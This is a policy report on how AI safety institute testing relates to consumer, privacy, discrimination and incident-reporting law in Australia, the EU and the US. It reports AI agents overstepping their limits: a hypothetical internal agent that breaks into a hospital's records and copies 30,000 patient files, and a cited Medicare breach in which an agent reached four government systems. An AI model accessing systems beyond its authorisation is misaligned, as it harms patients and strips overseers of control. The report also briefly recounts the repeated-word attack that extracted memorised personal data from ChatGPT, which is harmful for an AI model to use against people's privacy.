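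The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and the Greens secured a right for individuals to sue and an increase in the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), pointed out that the original plan had no dedicated right to compensation for people already harmed. People psychologically harmed by a chatbot may find the new right to sue more useful than the untested rules on safety defects.

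Australians apparently could not yet sue under the digital duty of care law on 2 December, when Taylor (2026) wrote in *Digital duty of care laws* that they "could soon have the right to sue". The opposition calls the law a threat to free speech and has promised to repeal it if elected in 2028.

The duty wouldn't cover the refund example, because a false statement about sale items isn't seriously harmful material. The law also leaves out low-risk small businesses. UTS (2026) criticised the September draft for defining a safe online environment so narrowly that it probably wouldn't cover risks to elections or fundamental rights.

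Where the duty does apply, an institute's tests could matter a good deal, because the law is about harms that companies can foresee. If the institute reported that a popular chatbot gave dangerous advice to simulated teenagers in 5% of long conversations, the company could hardly say later that it had no warning. The institute could also repeat the test after the company made changes, to see whether the changes worked.

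### American cases

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly relies on an old ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

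The FTC's 2025 case against Workado shows how test results can help enforce consumer law. The company had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. Workado agreed to stop making claims that it couldn't support.

In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patients' records to hospitals and claimed a rate of severe errors below 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. To support such a claim with 95% confidence, a company would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries, even if it found no severe errors.

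Other cases are about harm more than advertising. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that the company had endangered children. State actions can be expensive. Information Age reports that Meta agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle several states' claims that it had targeted young social media users with features designed to keep them engaged.

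The cases against Workado and Pieces did not rely on the American institute. It now focuses on national security risks, so it has little reason to check how well a text detector works. It could still help with a case about a frontier model if a company had advertised safeguards that the institute knew to be weak.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so European courts will have less need to decide whether software is a good or a service. A maker can also be liable for defects caused by updates under its control. Treasury thought Australia might change its own liability defence in roughly the same way.

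The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Treasury saw too little evidence for easing the burden of proof in Australia, but it was assessing a separate EU proposal on AI liability, which the European Commission has since withdrawn.

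The Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) presents it as aimed partly at AI agents. Australia and the Commission therefore both think that agents may need new consumer rules.

The EU adopted the liability directive in October 2024, less than a year after Britain opened the first institute, so institute findings could hardly have influenced it. They may be more useful in court, where someone in Germany injured by an AI product could offer a British test result as evidence of a defect. But proof that the product had broken an EU safety rule would probably help more, because the company would then have to show that its product was not defective.

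## How does it bear on privacy, discrimination and human rights law?

Unlike consumer law, which mostly protects buyers, privacy law also protects people who have never used a product. This matters for AI because a model may have learned their phone numbers or medical histories from its training data. An institute can test whether a model reveals such information or treats ethnic groups differently. But privacy, discrimination and human rights law often depends on whether something is necessary, reasonable or proportionate, and a test result is only part of the evidence for that.

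### Does a trained model contain personal data?

A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can open the file and read a list of names. Some regulators therefore thought privacy law didn't apply to the model itself. In July 2024, for example, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data, so storing a model is not by itself "processing" under the GDPR.

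Researchers had already shown that models can reproduce parts of their training text. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began producing other text, some of it memorised, including people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200, although the chatbot had seemed fairly safe in ordinary conversation.

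Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit, whether an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. A model built to supply personal data, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice, is never anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are both "insignificant": that somebody extracts a person's data directly from the model, and that the model gives the data out in reply to a query, whether or not the user wanted it. Regulators have to consider every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, given the method's cost and the available technology.

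If the model contains personal data, a company that runs it has to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, even if the developer broke the law in training it. A developer with a dubious training set therefore has a strong incentive to show that its model can't leak personal data, and the evidence for that is mostly technical.

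The EU's highest court has since made the legal test depend more on who holds the data. In September 2025 it ruled on comments that an EU banking agency had passed to the accounting firm Deloitte with code numbers in place of names. The court held that such data can be personal for an organisation that can link the codes to people, but not for one that has no reasonable way to do so. The case wasn't about AI, but by analogy a model might contain personal data for its developer, who has the training set, and perhaps not for a small firm that can only query it.

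In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions on a similar question about copyright. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it didn't store them. A Munich court then held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts could make them reproduce the words. These were first-instance rulings about different models under different laws, but they fit the EDPB's view that the answer depends on evidence about the particular model.

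### What a leak test leaves to the regulator

Suppose an institute picks 10,000 people at random from a model's training data, tries to extract each person's phone number, and gets none. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 15,000 people if the training data covered 50 million. Under the EDPB's standard, the risk must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average isn't enough. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so a good tester would look hardest at people whose details appear on many websites.

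The choice of attacks matters as much as the number of people. The EDPB warns that passing tests of well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Few testers would have thought of the repeated-word trick beforehand, for example. A filter on a chatbot's replies can also stop it from giving out a phone number without removing the number from the model. A tester who can only send queries is testing the filter as well as the model, so an institute needs a copy of the model's parameters to test the model itself. Companies don't have to provide one under voluntary access.

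The privacy regulator then has to decide whether the remaining risk is insignificant. The EDPB would let regulators expect different levels of testing for a model available only to a company's employees and one open to the public. An institute could say how hard an attack is, but whether anyone is "reasonably likely" to try it is a legal judgement.

If the model contains personal data, the company needs a legal basis for using it. Many companies rely on "legitimate interests", for which the EDPB describes three steps. First, the company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a fraud detector. Second, it must need the personal data for that purpose, meaning that no less intrusive method would work. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

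An institute could help most with the second step. If a fraud detector trained without personal data catches as much fraud as one trained with it, the company doesn't need the data. Experiments on a model can't show how to balance the interests in the third step, which depends on such things as whether people knew their posts were public and what they could reasonably expect a company to do with them. In May 2025 a Cologne court weighed these interests and refused, in a preliminary ruling, to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts.

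### Australia's unfinished privacy reform

Australia is moving towards a similar balancing test. On 31 August 2026 the government published a draft bill. Its main measures include a "fair and reasonable test" for handling personal information, stricter standards for consent, and a right to have large digital platforms erase one's data, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026). Ford explains in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* that an organisation couldn't rely on consent alone under the new test. It would have to consider how sensitive the information is, what people expect, what harm might follow, and whether the use is proportionate to the purpose.

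Of these, the institute has most to offer on harm. For instance, it could report how easily a stranger can get health details out of a chatbot. It could also check whether personal data has been erased. Deleting someone's posts from a database is easy, but removing what a model has learned from them may require retraining the model or using methods that only partly work. The Attorney-General's Department's draft *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) has a part headed "Technically impossible or infeasible" among its provisions on access and erasure. If a company says it can't remove someone's data from a model, the regulator will want a second opinion from people who know how models work.

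The bill is still a draft. Submissions closed on 18 September, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) describes the bill as "subject to further consideration by government". It follows about 900 written submissions over several years, so an institute that opened in 2026 missed most of the debate.

### The rule on automated decisions

One part of the first round of reform, which parliament passed in 2024, starts on 10 December 2026. Organisations under the Privacy Act will have to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, sets out three conditions:

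- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly, for better or worse.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must then list the kinds of personal information involved and the kinds of decision, separating decisions the program makes alone from those it helps a person make. The term "computer program" is broad enough to cover chatbots and ordinary office software.

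The hard cases will be programs that advise a human. A tester could give officials the same file twice, with opposite recommendations from the program, and see how often they follow its advice. The program is in effect making the decision if they nearly always follow it, and has less influence if they mostly ignore it. The OAIC's paper included a fictional case of generative AI with human oversight and asked for views on it. On 30 September the OAIC published further material for organisations in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

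The rule is fairly weak. It gives people no right to contest a decision or ask for information about it, and the organisation doesn't have to tell them that a program decided their case. The OAIC calls it "less onerous" than the law in Western Australia. Since July 2026, organisations covered by that state's law have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain the process on request, and let them ask for human intervention. The national law also exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less, which probably includes many landlords.

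The OAIC expects the disclosures to help people use other laws. Someone who learns that an insurer or employer automates its decisions might suspect discrimination and complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which investigates and conciliates such complaints. Journalists and advocacy groups could plausibly use the disclosures this way, but ordinary applicants rarely read privacy policies, even though 89% of Australians surveyed by the OAIC said they should have a right to know when automated decisions use their information and could affect them.

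The regulator now has more ways to enforce the law. OAIC (2026) announced on 3 December that it had issued its first infringement and compliance notices, using powers introduced by the recent reforms.

Government agencies already had a duty to publish how they make decisions, but few were open about automation. In October 2025 the OAIC checked the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. It found that four (17%) disclosed doing so and two (9%) were probably using automation without disclosing it. The OAIC couldn't tell whether the other 17 used automation, which is not reassuring. A news item on the website of Kate Chaney MP (2026) described automation as "being used across at least 23 government agencies". This overstates the finding, because the review established that all 23 had the authority to automate decisions, not that they all did so.

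### Robodebt

Australians have good reason to worry about automated government decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, the federal welfare scheme Robodebt used tax records to claim debts from people who had received benefits. It affected about half a million people, and correcting it cost taxpayers around $2 billion, according to UTS (2026).

The scheme averaged annual income, which needs no AI. In a simplified example, someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Tax records show $26,000 for the year. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, counts the resulting $1,000 a fortnight as undeclared income for the time on benefits, and issues a demand for repayment.

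A tester who checked the program against its specification would have found nothing wrong, because it did the arithmetic correctly. Comparing the debts with people's payslips would have been very useful, because it would have shown that many were false. But the scheme was unlawful because the government treated an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Lawyers could see that from the social security statute, without any test.

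In July 2023, a royal commission on the scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way for people to seek review. It also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit the systems, including for fairness and bias. Chaney told parliament that the government had accepted both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, and ministers put the framework on their list of AI safety priorities in July 2026. Fraser cites it as one of several old policies that the government had neglected and then presented as new.

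The framework still didn't exist in September 2026, when Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill to create one, according to her page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Her bill would set up a public register of automated government systems under the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. UTS had warned in June that a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would allow automated decisions about disabled people's support with few safeguards.

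The AI Safety Institute could do some of the technical work the royal commission had in mind, such as checking a system's outputs against real cases. It couldn't do all of it, because it has no power to demand records from another agency. It also focuses on advanced AI, whereas Robodebt did enormous harm without using AI.

### From a gap in error rates to discrimination

People are probably most tempted to treat a measurement as a legal conclusion when the issue is discrimination. In a hypothetical example, a tool screens rental applications from two ethnic groups, and we know which applicants would pay the rent reliably.

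| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would pay reliably | 800 | 600 |
| Reliable payers whom the tool accepts | 720 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Unreliable payers whom the tool accepts | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Accepted in total | 800 (80%) | 600 (60%) |

The tool treats the groups equally on two measures: it accepts 90% of reliable payers in each group, and 90% of the people it accepts in each group turn out to be reliable. But an unreliable payer in group A is much more likely to get a flat than one in group B. Better design can't make the tool equal on all three measures if it still makes mistakes and the groups differ in the share of people who pay reliably. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and that choice can't be made from statistics alone.

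Real tests are also harder than this. Nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have paid, so a tester has to estimate it. The payment records may themselves reflect earlier discrimination, for example if employers pay group B less.

Australian law has two main tests for discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse than a comparable person because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination is imposing a condition that applies to everyone but disadvantages one group, and that isn't reasonable in the circumstances. If the rental tool uses ethnicity to mark people down, the landlord has a serious legal problem whatever the error rates are. If it uses the length of a person's last job, a court would have to weigh the disadvantage to group B against the landlord's reasons for using it.

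A tester can inform that comparison by reporting error rates and also by measuring how the tool performs without the disputed condition. Suppose that removing job length narrows the gap in acceptance rates from 20 percentage points to 8 and leaves the tool almost as accurate. The landlord would then find it hard to argue that the condition was reasonable. If removing it makes the tool useless, the landlord has a stronger argument but could still lose.

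It may be unclear whether there was a decision to complain about. An employer could target a job advertisement so that few women see it, and the women who miss it never apply, so they are never rejected. The OAIC used a fictional discriminatory job advertisement to ask for views on what "making a decision" means under the new transparency rule.

### Testing for bias needs data about groups

A tester usually has to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently, and ethnicity is among the information that privacy law protects most strictly. The smaller the group, the more of this data the tester needs. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up about 4% of Australia's population, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 40 of them. If the tool wrongly rejected eight of the 40, the error rate would be 20%, with a margin of roughly 12 points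 either way. To get a useful answer, the tester would have to find many more people from that group and record their ethnicity.

The European Data Protection Board accepts that a company may process personal data to avoid bias if it clearly identifies that purpose and needs the data, for instance because synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't work. The GDPR gives extra protection to data on ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, but Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission covers only the providers, so a public testing institute would need its own legal basis. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and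 models.

In Australia, organisations generally need consent to collect information about someone's ethnic origin. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, which can distort the results of bias studies. The draft privacy bill includes a schedule on the research exception, which could matter for these studies, depending on whom the final wording covers.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by using invented applicants. They can send a tool hundreds of pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, and count how often the answer changes. This requires no personal data, and an institute could do it with a frontier model in an afternoon. It wouldn't detect the job-length problem, though, because both applications in each pair have the same job history.

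### Can a security-focused institute advise on rights?

The British government largely answered this question for its own institute in 2025, when it removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus. That is a defensible use of scarce testers, especially as Britain has separate regulators for privacy and equality. But those regulators can't easily test frontier models themselves. If nobody else does, they will have less evidence about bias, and biased models can appear unbiased.

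Australia's institute has a wider stated remit. At a forum in July 2026, its head, Kate Conroy, set out plans to deal with immediate harms as well as frontier risks, "with attention to those affecting the most marginalised and vulnerable", as Weatherall paraphrased her. But when the Australian Government listed the institute's work later that month, it did not specifically mention discrimination.

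In 2021, the Australian Human Rights Commission recommended creating an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office that would help regulators build technical skills, monitor uses of AI that threatened human rights, and give policymakers expert advice on AI and rights. The government's AI safety institute does some of this, but it is a unit of the industry department, and protecting human rights isn't part of its founding purpose in the way the Commission wanted.

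A security remit can also bias an institute's advice. Testers who study misuse will naturally want companies to watch for it, perhaps by keeping every conversation and scanning it for signs of a planned attack. That might prevent serious crimes, but it would also mean reading the private messages of millions of people, some of whom use chatbots to discuss their health or marriages. An institute that looked only at attacks could recommend this without noticing the loss of privacy, so its advice should go to the privacy regulator before a minister.

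A security-focused institute should still report facts that matter for rights. If its testers find that a safeguard blocks harmless requests far more often in Arabic than in English, they should tell the Human Rights Commission. The testers are much less qualified to say whether the difference is unlawful or what parliament should do about it.

### Questions that no test can settle

An AI safety institute could produce useful measurements of how often a shop's facial recognition system makes mistakes, but these can't show whether scanning every visitor is justified. Suppose 10,000 people visit a shop each day, and five of them are on its list of known offenders. If the system catches 90% of those five and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces four or five correct alarms and about ten false ones. With a better system that cut the false alarms to one a day, fewer innocent people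 would have an unpleasant encounter with a guard, but the shop would still be scanning 10,000 faces to catch at most five people.

The Australian hardware chain Bunnings scanned customers' faces in more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021 to protect its staff and stock from repeat offenders. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that this had breached the Privacy Act, partly because it interfered with the privacy of everyone who walked in. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal decided that the threat of violence and theft had justified the scanning, although Bunnings should have told customers about it properly. The Commissioner and the tribunal differed mainly over how much intrusion the threat could justify. The draft privacy bill has a part on "permitted general situations", the exceptions that Bunnings relied on, so parliament may get to reconsider the question.

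Similar choices arise with automated decisions and with speech. Even if a test showed that a program assesses disability claims more accurately than officials do, some claimants would still want a human to hear them. If a filter removed 95% of threats from a social network but also 2% of legitimate political posts, people could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether to use it.

Australia has no national human rights act under which a court could settle such disputes, although Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have their own acts. Federal disputes mostly go to parliament, where every bill needs a statement on whether it is compatible with human rights. A minister who wanted companies to scan private conversations for planned attacks could cite the institute's detection rates in that statement, but would still have to explain why the intrusion was justified.

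## When do AI rules duplicate or contradict existing law?

New AI rules mostly cause trouble when they require work that an older law already requires, but with a different deadline, definition or recipient. Direct contradictions are rarer. Both problems are easy to see in incident reporting, because one event can start several deadlines.

### Gap, overlap, duplication and conflict

A gap is a harm that no rule covers. Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) gave the example of pricing algorithms in a 2023 submission. If rival shops' algorithms each learn to keep prices high, customers may pay cartel prices, but the shops have probably broken no law because they made no agreement.

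Overlap between two rules is harmless when one action satisfies both. A shop whose chatbot gives customers false information about refunds may break two sections of the Australian Consumer Law, and it can comply with both by making the chatbot's answers accurate.

Rules duplicate each other when they require the same work twice. For example, if a bank has to report one hack to two agencies on separate forms, the second agency may learn only what the first could have passed on.

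Two rules conflict when a company can't obey both, or when obeying one defeats the purpose of the other. For example, one rule might require a company to delete a customer's chats when she asks, while another requires it to keep all chats for two years in case investigators need them. Legislators can often prevent this by stating which rule takes priority. OAIC's *Notifiable Data Breach (NDB) scheme* describes such a provision in Australia's Privacy Act, under which the duty to report a data breach does not apply where it is inconsistent with a federal secrecy law.

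### One night at an Australian hospital

Suppose a frontier company asks an agent it is running internally to research the cost of surgery. At 2 am on Monday 1 March, the agent gets into a private hospital's records system and copies the files of 30,000 patients. The hospital's systems all keep working. An automatic alarm goes off, but the hospital's security staff don't see it until they start work at 9 am.

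Because the hospital has a general intensive care unit, it falls under the law on critical infrastructure. Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Notification of Cyber Security Incidents* (2026), the reporting period starts when a hospital becomes aware of an incident, and an alarm alone doesn't count as awareness. This hospital therefore becomes aware at 9 am, while one that expects staff to check alarms around the clock would become aware at 2 am. The rule has the slightly perverse effect of giving hospitals with better monitoring a deadline a few hours earlier.

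The table shows who has to report. ASD is the Australian Signals Directorate, whose cyber security centre receives the infrastructure reports. The OAIC is the privacy regulator.

| Who | What | To whom | By when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Breach of confidentiality, with services still running | ASD | 72 hours after becoming aware (Thursday, 9 am) | In force |
| Hospital | Incident that materially disrupts essential services | ASD | 12 hours after becoming aware of the disruption | In force |
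| Hospital | Assessment of a suspected data breach | Internal | 30 calendar days at most (31 March) | In force |
| Hospital | Statement about a breach likely to cause serious harm | OAIC | As soon as practicable | In force |
| Hospital | Notice of the same breach | Affected patients | As soon as practicable | In force |
| Hospital | Breach involving My Health Record, the national system of patient records | The system's operator and the OAIC | As soon as practicable | In force, and replaces the ordinary privacy notice |
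| AI developer | Incident involving its model | The planned AI regulator | "Rapidly", with no number of hours yet | Proposed |

The 30 days are for working out whether the breach is serious. A hospital that already has good reason to believe it is serious can't wait the full 30 days. OAIC's *Data breach incidents* gives "as soon as practicable" as the deadline for both the statement and the notice to patients.

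The hospital's response can also change its deadline. If it shuts down essential services to contain the breach, Home Affairs treats that as a sign of significant impact, and the hospital has 12 hours to make a second report. A small hospital could easily be writing that report while moving patients elsewhere.

Some of this is duplication, since ASD and the OAIC both need to know what happened and when. But ASD's staff want to stop the intruder and warn other hospitals, while the OAIC's want to make sure patients hear about it. One form could give both agencies the basic facts, but it couldn't replace the letter to patients.

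Australian law already prevents a few duplicate reports. If a hospital and its cloud provider hold the same records, one data breach notice counts for both. The exception for My Health Record also prevents duplicate reports, but it is narrow. In an example from the OAIC, a practice manager snoops in My Health Record and then in the clinic's own database, and the clinic has to report the two acts under different laws.

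### What the planned duty would add

On the most natural reading of current law, the developer is the only party with no duty to report, because it doesn't run the hospital and wasn't responsible for protecting the records. The planned duty would close this gap, so it wouldn't mainly duplicate existing law.

It would leave another gap, though, because nobody has announced a duty to tell the hospital. The plan is for the developer to notify the government, and White reports that the notice would go to the new AI regulator. If the hospital's alarm had failed, the hospital would depend on officials to pass the message on, and none of its own deadlines would start until they did. After the Medicare breach, the government took nine days to tell its own AI Safety Institute.

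Someone also has to match the two reports, because it might not be obvious that they describe the same incident. The hospital would report an unknown intruder, and the developer would report an agent that had accessed a server it wasn't meant to.

PM&C asked the government to consider "time-bound" reporting, so the final law will presumably set a deadline in hours or days. If drafters choose 72 hours from awareness, the developer and the hospital would at least have the same deadline. The definition of an incident is also still open, and it needs to cover more than hacking. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler point out that the government defines cyber incidents by damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon damages none of these. An AI reporting law that borrowed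 the cyber definition unchanged would duplicate existing reports and miss the cases that most need a new rule.

### The same night in the European Union

If the hospital were in the EU, it would have to make more reports. The GDPR covers the patients' data, and the AI Act covers the developer. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers most hospitals that aren't small, through national laws that several countries passed late.

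| Who | What | To whom | By when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Early warning of a significant cyber incident | National cyber response team or authority | 24 hours (Tuesday, 9 am) | In force, through national law |
| Hospital | Fuller notification | Same | 72 hours (Thursday, 9 am) | In force, through national law |
| Hospital | Final report | Same | One month after the fuller notification | In force, through national law |
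| Hospital | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | In force; 96 hours proposed |
| Hospital | Notice of a high-risk breach | Affected patients | Without undue delay | In force |
| Maker of the hospital's software | Vulnerability that an attacker is exploiting | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available | In force since 11 September 2026 |
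| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days at most, and 2 or 10 in the gravest cases | Postponed with the other high-risk duties |

The last row probably wouldn't apply, since a research agent is not one of the act's high-risk uses. For the developer of the underlying model, a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company that signed it has five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for most other serious harms. It is less clear that the duty applies at all if the company had not yet put the model on the market, which was roughly the situation with the Medicare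 agent.

Several of these rules are written as if a malicious person caused the incident. The hospital must indicate in its early warning whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts. The software maker must report a vulnerability if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it, but an agent that nobody told to break in may not count as one. Australia's infrastructure rules are better on this point because, according to Home Affairs, unauthorised access doesn't have to be intentional, so the hospital doesn't need to work out what the agent was trying to do.

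The EU also has a rule against punishing one failure twice. If a data protection authority fines the hospital for a breach, the cybersecurity authority can't fine it again for the same conduct, though the hospital still has to deal with both authorities.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus in November 2025 as two bills. One amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The other, which would amend privacy, data and cybersecurity law, is still pending.

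Machinery was the clearest case of duplication. A manufacturer whose industrial robot relied on AI for a safety function faced requirements under both the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. The amended act leaves such products to the machinery regulation, to which the Commission can add AI requirements. For other products, the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where a sector's own law has similar ones. Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and their own sector's law for now, although a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would treat them more like machinery.

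The amendment also eased a conflict by extending the AI Act's permission to use data on ethnicity or health in bias checks beyond high-risk systems to other systems and models. It made the AI Office the main supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so that the company doesn't have to deal with 27 national authorities. National authorities still supervise some areas, such as law enforcement.

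Much of the relief only postpones duties. Those for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. The delay gives standards bodies time to write requirements that fit with older ones, but it doesn't remove duplicate duties.

The pending bill would help the hospital more directly. The hospital would have 96 hours to report a data breach, would report only breaches likely to pose a high risk, and would send its reports through a single website run by ENISA. The EU's privacy regulators supported these changes in February 2026 but objected to the bill's narrower definition of personal data. Even if the bill passes unchanged, the hospital would still have to meet the separate cybersecurity deadlines of 24 and 72 hours.

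### The American fight over state laws

In the United States, the argument is mostly about whether states should regulate AI at all. Congress can override state law, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he regarded as excessive state regulation of AI. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states. It also gave the commerce secretary 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The order named and criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It also called for a federal bill to override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

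An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a federal agency using powers that Congress gave it, or a court that finds the state law unconstitutional. Congress had not passed a general override by early December 2026, and none of the main bills to create a federal AI regulator would displace stronger state laws.

Supporters of pre-emption can point to incident reporting as an example of duplication. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. A company can obey both laws by reporting to each state within the shorter deadline, so they don't conflict. But complying with 20 such laws would take more work, and the burden would be greatest for smaller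 developers if the laws covered them.

Opponents of pre-emption have the better argument for now, because there is hardly any federal law to replace the state rules. Pre-emption without a federal standard would end the duplication but leave a gap in regulation.

The order gave the job of judging state laws to the commerce secretary, not to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American institute, though the center is part of the secretary's department. If the secretary asked the center's staff which state testing rules are technically pointless, they could probably give a useful answer. The states would have reason to distrust that answer, since the department had already been told to look for laws to remove.

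### What overlap costs

Few good measurements of duplication exist, and none isolates AI rules. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. Of these, 45 were in force, administered by 22 agencies. The count shows how far duplication can go in a field older than AI regulation, but it doesn't measure what the rules cost.

Estimates of the burden of duplicate rules come mainly from organizations with a stake in the answer. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, reported that its members' security chiefs spent 30% to 50% of their time on compliance. That figure covers all compliance work, much of which isn't duplicated. The European Commission expected its own wider simplification package to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, but most of that package had nothing to do with AI.

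*A harder target*, by geomastery, reports that Australia's Home Affairs department conceded, in a review of the national cyber security strategy, that compliance reporting takes scarce staff away from responding to incidents. This is probably the most important burden in the hospital example. The form may take only a few hours, but those hours fall in the first three days, when the same few people are trying to find out what the intruder took.

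The total burden of infrastructure reporting seems to have been small, at least at first. The 47 reports counted in iTnews' *Gov sees 47 mandatory cyber incident reports in nine months* (2023) average about five a month across 11 sectors. Without a high threshold for reporting, reports of misaligned AI behaviour could far outnumber these.

### Why some overlap is worth paying for

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government can work like a spare engine on an aircraft. Suppose the privacy regulator notices 70% of serious AI incidents and the AI regulator notices 60%. If each notices incidents independently of the other, 12% of incidents escape both (0.3 × 0.4). Removing the AI regulator to save money would raise the share of missed incidents to 30%.

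Overlap between two regulators is most useful when they learn of incidents from different sources, such as patients' complaints at one and model evaluations at the other. If both rely only on companies' reports, both will miss the incidents that companies hide, and the second regulator adds little. Overlap can also lead staff at each agency to assume that the other is handling a difficult case.

In 2019, for example, Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining people's data from different services without their consent. Facebook's lead privacy regulator, in Ireland, had not done this. Facebook's parent company, Meta, objected that a competition authority had no power to apply privacy law. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a competition authority could consider privacy law when deciding a competition case, provided it consulted the privacy regulators and didn't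 contradict their decisions. The ruling kept the benefit of having a second regulator examine the same conduct and removed most of the risk of conflicting decisions.

The Medicare breach also supports sending incident warnings to a second recipient. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the agent reached four government systems, but OpenAI's warning went to one public inbox. A duplicate email to the AI Safety Institute would have taken OpenAI about a minute and saved the institute nine days.

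### Remedies, and where they fail

The easiest remedy is a gap analysis of existing law before drafting new rules. DP-REG supported one in 2023, two years before the Productivity Commission did. The idea is sensible, though regulators naturally prefer reforms that rely on their own statutes. The analysis also needs a fairly stable set of laws. Parliament has passed the digital duty of care and the government has drafted a privacy bill since Baker McKenzie listed both as priorities in August 2026, so an analysis done then would already be partly out of date. The Office of AI could repeat the analysis before the AI bill reaches parliament.

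A single reporting point saves companies from working out whom to tell. Australia has one for infrastructure, where reports go to ASD's centre, which passes them to the regulator. The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) proposed something similar, in which the national cyber agency would receive reports at the same time as regulators. But a single reporting point doesn't align deadlines or definitions, as the EU's pending bill shows. It can also become a single point of failure if nobody reads the reports.

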